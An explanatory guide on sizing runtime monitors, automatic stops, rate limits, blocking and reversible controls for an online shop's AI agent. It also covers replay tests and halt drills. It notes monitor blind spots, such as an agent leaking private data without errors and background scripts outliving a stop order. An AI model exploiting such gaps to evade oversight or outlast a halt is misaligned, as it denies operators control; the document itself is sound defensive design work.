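Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers, edits their records, pays refunds and sometimes writes a script to tidy the database. It acts every 1.5 seconds, and the operator will tolerate 20 unreviewed actions once something goes wrong. That leaves 30 seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

Records reach the monitor after 5 seconds, and stopping the agent takes another 5. The CUSUM detector needs about seven actions, or 10.5 seconds, to recognise a struggling agent. This leaves 9.5 seconds of the 30-second limit for the decision, which is too short for a person. A 35-second stop, like OpenAI's, would exceed the limit by itself.

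If software stops the agent as soon as the detector raises an alarm, the sum is:

**exposure = actions the detector needs + fixed delay / cadence = 7 + 10 / 1.5 ≈ 14 actions**

That is within the limit. But if the shop switches to a model that acts every half second, exposure rises to 27, even with the same monitor. The design works only if the agent leaves at least 0.77 seconds between actions.

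An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt good work, so the operator may prefer to have a person decide. If the decision takes five minutes, the operator could slow the agent. The detector still uses up seven actions, so the other 13 have to cover 310 seconds, or about 24 seconds each. That would make the agent sixteen times slower all day. Slowing it only after an alarm is better. By then it has taken about ten actions, and one action every 32 seconds would keep it within the limit while the person decides. The actions have to be spaced out, because delaying each one by the same amount, as the exchanges' speed bumps do, would leave their rate unchanged. Pausing the agent completely is simpler if a pause wouldn't break anything.

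The other options are to block actions or make them reversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger real-time controls where the stakes are high, the action is irreversible or the agent has wide freedom. For the shop, that might mean:

| Action | What happens | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Runs at once, but the task pauses after 200 different customers | Count, kept by the database |
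| Edit a record | Runs at once, and the old version remains for seven days | Reversible, on a clock |
| Send an email | Waits in an outbox for ten minutes | Reversible, on a clock |
| Pay a refund or delete an account | Waits for a person, and lapses if nobody answers | Blocking check |
| Run a script on the database | Makes a trial run, then waits for a person if it would change more than 20 records | Count and blocking check |

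Without the last row, 20 unreviewed scripts could change ten million records and still be within the operator's limit. That limit counts every change equally, so a shop whose records vary widely in value could weight it by each change's effect instead.

The outbox helps only if something raises an alarm within ten minutes. The detector would miss an agent that sends private data without making errors, so a blocking check should also look for customer details addressed to the wrong person. For changes to the shop's own systems, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests giving agents a tool that proposes a change alongside each tool that makes one. The company's usual software then applies the proposed change, records it and can undo it.

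The operator also has to decide whether the 20-action limit applies to each agent or is shared by all of them. If the shop runs 50 agents and the limit is shared, they use it up in 0.6 seconds. Neither a person nor the automatic stop could act in time, so the operator would have to rely on blocking actions or being able to reverse them.

### Replays and halt drills

The shop should first measure how often its agents act, since every figure in the design depends on it. It needs the typical gap between actions, the shortest gaps and the longest pause, not just an average. It should measure these for one agent and for the whole group, at both the tool and the database. A new model, a faster service or a change to the tools is a reason to measure again.

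The next test is to replay logs of past work at different speeds, as Modgil did. The operator might use the original gaps between entries, then gaps ten times shorter and twenty times longer. A step-based detector should raise the same alarms each time. If it doesn't, some part of it still depends on a clock, perhaps a timeout that records a slow tool as a failure. Time-based controls should react to elapsed time, so they need a test in which the log has no entries for an hour or a key passes its expiry date.

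The replayed logs should include planted harmful actions, because a detector that never raises an alarm also gives identical results at every speed. A replay can't show how an agent would respond to being refused or slowed, so testing this requires a live run in an isolated copy of the system. Reid and colleagues recommend causing faults there, such as delayed replies, corrupted results and missing sub-agents, and measuring whether the system contains or amplifies them.

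Finally, the operator should time a real halt. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists time-to-contain among the measures that security teams can calculate from records of agents' work. In a drill, a harmless agent could launch two sub-agents and a background script that adds one to a counter in a test database every tenth of a second. Someone would then trigger an alarm, preferably at a weekend, without telling the staff on duty.

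The drill ends when the counter stops, not when a screen shows that the agent has stopped. If the model's output ends 4 seconds after the stop order but the script runs for another 90 seconds, the halt took 94 seconds. At 1,000 operations a second, the script would have completed 94,000 operations in that time.
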